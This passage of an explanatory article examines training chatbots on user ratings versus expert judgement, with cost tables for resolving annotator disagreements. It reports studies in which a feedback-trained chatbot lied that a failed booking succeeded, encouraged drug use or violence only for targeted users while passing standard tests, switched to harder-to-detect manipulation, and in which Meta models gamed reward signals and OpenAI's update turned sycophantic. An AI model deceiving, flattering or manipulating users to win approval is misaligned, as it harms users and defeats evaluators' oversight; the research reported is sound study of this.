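| Wrong | 30% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but flattering | 1% | 4% | 44% | 98% |
| Thumbs-up rate | 58% | 69% | 79% | 90% |

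Light training on user ratings helps because it mostly replaces wrong answers with sound ones. Once few plainly wrong answers remain, the model can gain more approval only by flattering users. The thumbs-up rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number could not tell when to stop training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of failure in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the failed attempt, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage users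 who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, and an average over all users would hardly have changed.

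Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but these had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiments used only simulated users, which Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behaviour in particular ways. The results therefore show how training on such ratings can affect a model, but don't show how common such ratings are. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

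The closest test with real users gave milder results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that users of Meta's AI chatbot can add to a message. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and gave it different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
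|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight it sometimes did so in every message, even when the user had shown no wish to leave. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain in hearts is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages.

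Before this training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts received across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. That correlation did not guarantee that the score would remain a good measure once a model was trained to raise it. It was also a correlation with hearts rather than accuracy, which the reward model judged poorly. Han and colleagues recommend using the reward model in release decisions only alongside separate checks of factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

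Training on a better signal can work well. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained a therapy chatbot on scores for clinical skill and safety. Human ratings of its skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. But signals from users are sometimes the better choice. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that small assistants trained on rewards from simulated users met more of a checklist's requirements than those trained on a separate judge's scores.

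### Meta's chatbot characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's unusually detailed account of using such signals in a product. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training reward came from preference models, which learned from trained annotators' choices between pairs of responses. Separate user-signal models predicted whether a user would, for example, give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation.

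The researchers found four faults in the user-signal models:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer it leads to. The model therefore learns to prefer a long answer to a question.
- **Conversation endings.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The model learns to value the pleasantries.
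- **Differences between tasks.** The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict ratings by recognising the task without judging the response.
- **Earlier messages.** A user who is already happy is likely to stay happy. The model gives the latest response credit for the user's mood.

All four are biases, so collecting more ratings would not remove them. Annotators who compare two responses to the same message avoid the last two, because both responses have the same task and earlier messages.

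Version 12 is the best-known failure in the project, but the evidence that user signals caused it is thin. Before each release, Meta calculated how often its preference models favoured the new version's responses over the old one's. It did this separately for conversations with the public and for internal test conversations. The table compares these win rates with the results of week-long A/B tests:

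| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had learned to score well with the preference model on public conversations without becoming more engaging. Both win rates in the table come from models trained on annotators' choices, so neither measures user ratings. But the paper gives the failure of "the V12 experiment" as one reason for no longer using user-signal models directly in reinforcement learning, which suggests that these models were part of version 12's reward. It doesn't give their weight or compare version 12 with a version trained without them. The fall in depth was also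 small, with a margin of error from −5.6% to −0.2%.

Meta afterwards used the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations only as extra scores for choosing training examples. It also adopted a rule that a win rate should stay below 65%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, but version 14 exceeded the limit on public conversations and still did well, as had version 11. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the other public versions. But only one version failed, so neither rule has been tested much.

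The final measure was engagement. Breadth is the average share of days, or other intervals, in the test period when a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among active users. Neither measures whether the conversations benefited users. A 19% gain in depth could come from more enjoyable stories or from lonely users who find it harder to stop. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may be a result of their problems as well as a cause, but the finding is a good reason not to treat engagement as a benefit in itself.

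### Settling conflicts over single answers

When two judgements of the same answer conflict, a developer can bring in a third reader, have a panel discuss the case, or ask the original judges to look again. To compare the costs and accuracy of these options, suppose two experts each judge 1,000 answers as acceptable or not, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 680 answers, 640 of them correctly, and disagree on 320.

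| Procedure | Judgements needed | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, no second opinion | 1,000 | 800 |
| Panel that defers to one of the two experts | 2,000, plus meetings | 800 |
| Third reader, as good as the others | 2,320 | 896 |
| Third reader who is right 95% of the time | 2,320 | 944 |
| Both experts judge the conflicting cases again | 2,640 | 845, with 102 still in conflict |

Using a third reader takes fewer judgements than having three experts judge all 1,000 answers and taking the majority, which would need 3,000 judgements to give the same 896 correct labels. The third reader should not know the earlier verdicts, or at least not who gave them, because a famous colleague's opinion is hard to ignore.

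A panel discussion can do better than any vote if one member knows something the others don't. A paediatrician who cites the guidance on giving water to infants should win the argument even when outnumbered. But if the panel just follows its senior member, the other experts' work is wasted. People defer to groups even on easy questions. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants comparing the lengths of lines joined a unanimous but plainly wrong majority about a third of the time. They were students among strangers, and experts may defer less, or more if a superior is in the room. Asking everyone to write down a verdict before the discussion at least preserves their independent judgements.

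Discussion is also expensive and doesn't always produce agreement. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies had discussed their differences beforehand and still applied different standards.

In a blind re-review, the same experts judge conflicting cases again without seeing their earlier verdicts. This is most useful for finding out why they disagree. If one of them made a mistake the first time, the conflict will often disappear. If both experts repeat their verdicts, they probably hold different standards, and the developer has to choose between those standards or keep both. The re-review should include some cases on which the experts agreed, so that they can't tell which ones are in dispute.

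The GPT-5 system card describes a simpler re-review, which OpenAI used to check an automated grader of factual claims. The grader and human reviewers agreed on 75% of claims. Staff inspected the rest and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans had, which is a reason not to side with people automatically. However, the card doesn't say whether the staff knew which verdict was the grader's, and inspecting only the disagreements can't reveal errors that both sides missed. In the example with two experts, there are 40 such errors, and none of the procedures in the table would correct them.

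Having more annotators judge each pair of responses is more valuable for testing a model than for training it. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs, then trained one preference model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On unanimous test pairs, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for a model without this training. On a test set with one verdict per pair, the first scored 59.0%, the second 60.2% and the model without this training 59.0%, so noise in the labels hid nearly all of the improvement. These annotators judged how engaging a response was, and errors in medical or legal labels may do more harm in training.

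### When one objection should be enough

A veto allows a single expert to block an answer or a release. It catches more dangers than a majority vote but also blocks more harmless answers. Suppose each of three experts notices 70% of dangerous answers and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are dangerous:

| Rule | Dangerous answers blocked | Harmless answers blocked |
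|---|---|---|
| Two of three must object | 7.8 | 28 |
| One objection is enough | 9.7 | 268 |

The veto stops about two more dangerous answers but also blocks about 240 more harmless ones. It is worth using only if letting a dangerous answer through is at least 127 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true when the answer could kill a baby, but hardly when it is a dull restaurant recommendation.

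If experts had vetoed the release of OpenAI's April update, the company could have delayed it for a week while it built a test for sycophancy, and would have lost little. A veto that leads to a specific test is easier to justify than one that ends the discussion, because the expert may be wrong. The expert should have to name the suspected fault and the evidence that would settle the matter.

### Giving each source its own question

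Developers can avoid many conflicts by asking users and experts different questions. Users can judge whether an answer was useful and pleasant, and experts can judge whether it was true and safe. The developer can then reject answers that fail the experts' standard and let users choose among the rest.

This differs from adding up weighted scores, as Han and colleagues did. Suppose two replies to a business plan receive these scores out of 100:

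| | Accuracy, from experts | Appeal, from users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply | 60 | 95 | 77.5 |
| Frank reply | 90 | 60 | 75 |

The flattering reply has the higher average score, because averaging lets enough charm make up for any error. If replies must score at least 80 for accuracy, the frank one ranks higher. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for future work, which would reward predicted hearts only when a response is also helpful enough.

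A minimum standard has to cover the right faults. The filter that Williams and colleagues used against harmful conversations was also a minimum standard, but the booking chatbot developed a form of manipulation that often passed it. Users' complaints and experts' spot checks are still needed to find faults that the standard doesn't cover.

### Matters of taste

There is a good case against letting experts overrule users about style. Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. An editor may think a reply is too chatty when a nervous beginner finds it encouraging, and the editor has no special knowledge of what the beginner enjoys. Experts also disagree with each other about tone, so giving them authority may only replace many users' tastes with one expert's.

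Letting users choose how a model behaves can avoid having to decide whether users or experts are right. After the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It promised users more control and said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on the default. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let users choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

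It can be hard to tell whether users and experts disagree about taste or substance. OpenAI's testers first described a problem with the model's tone, but the model was also endorsing bad ideas. One way to decide is to ask whether users would still want the behaviour if they knew what the expert knows. Someone who likes exclamation marks will probably still like them after learning that the chatbot uses them with everyone, but someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant would probably feel differently after learning that the chatbot praises every plan.

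Users' preferences also carry less weight when the harm falls on a few of them. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given sample, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 users in each group would include about 70 such people per group. If a new version harmed all 70 and they all stopped being satisfied, average satisfaction would fall by only 0.07 points. That is less than the 0.18-point difference that chance alone typically produces between the groups when about 80% of users are satisfied. Experts therefore have to look for such harm directly, and the other users' satisfaction is not evidence against what they find.

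The company that settles these conflicts has a stake in the outcome. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under such pressure can easily dismiss an expert's objection as a matter of taste. Developers can make this harder by writing down, before anyone sees the A/B results, which questions the experts will decide and what would make them block the launch.
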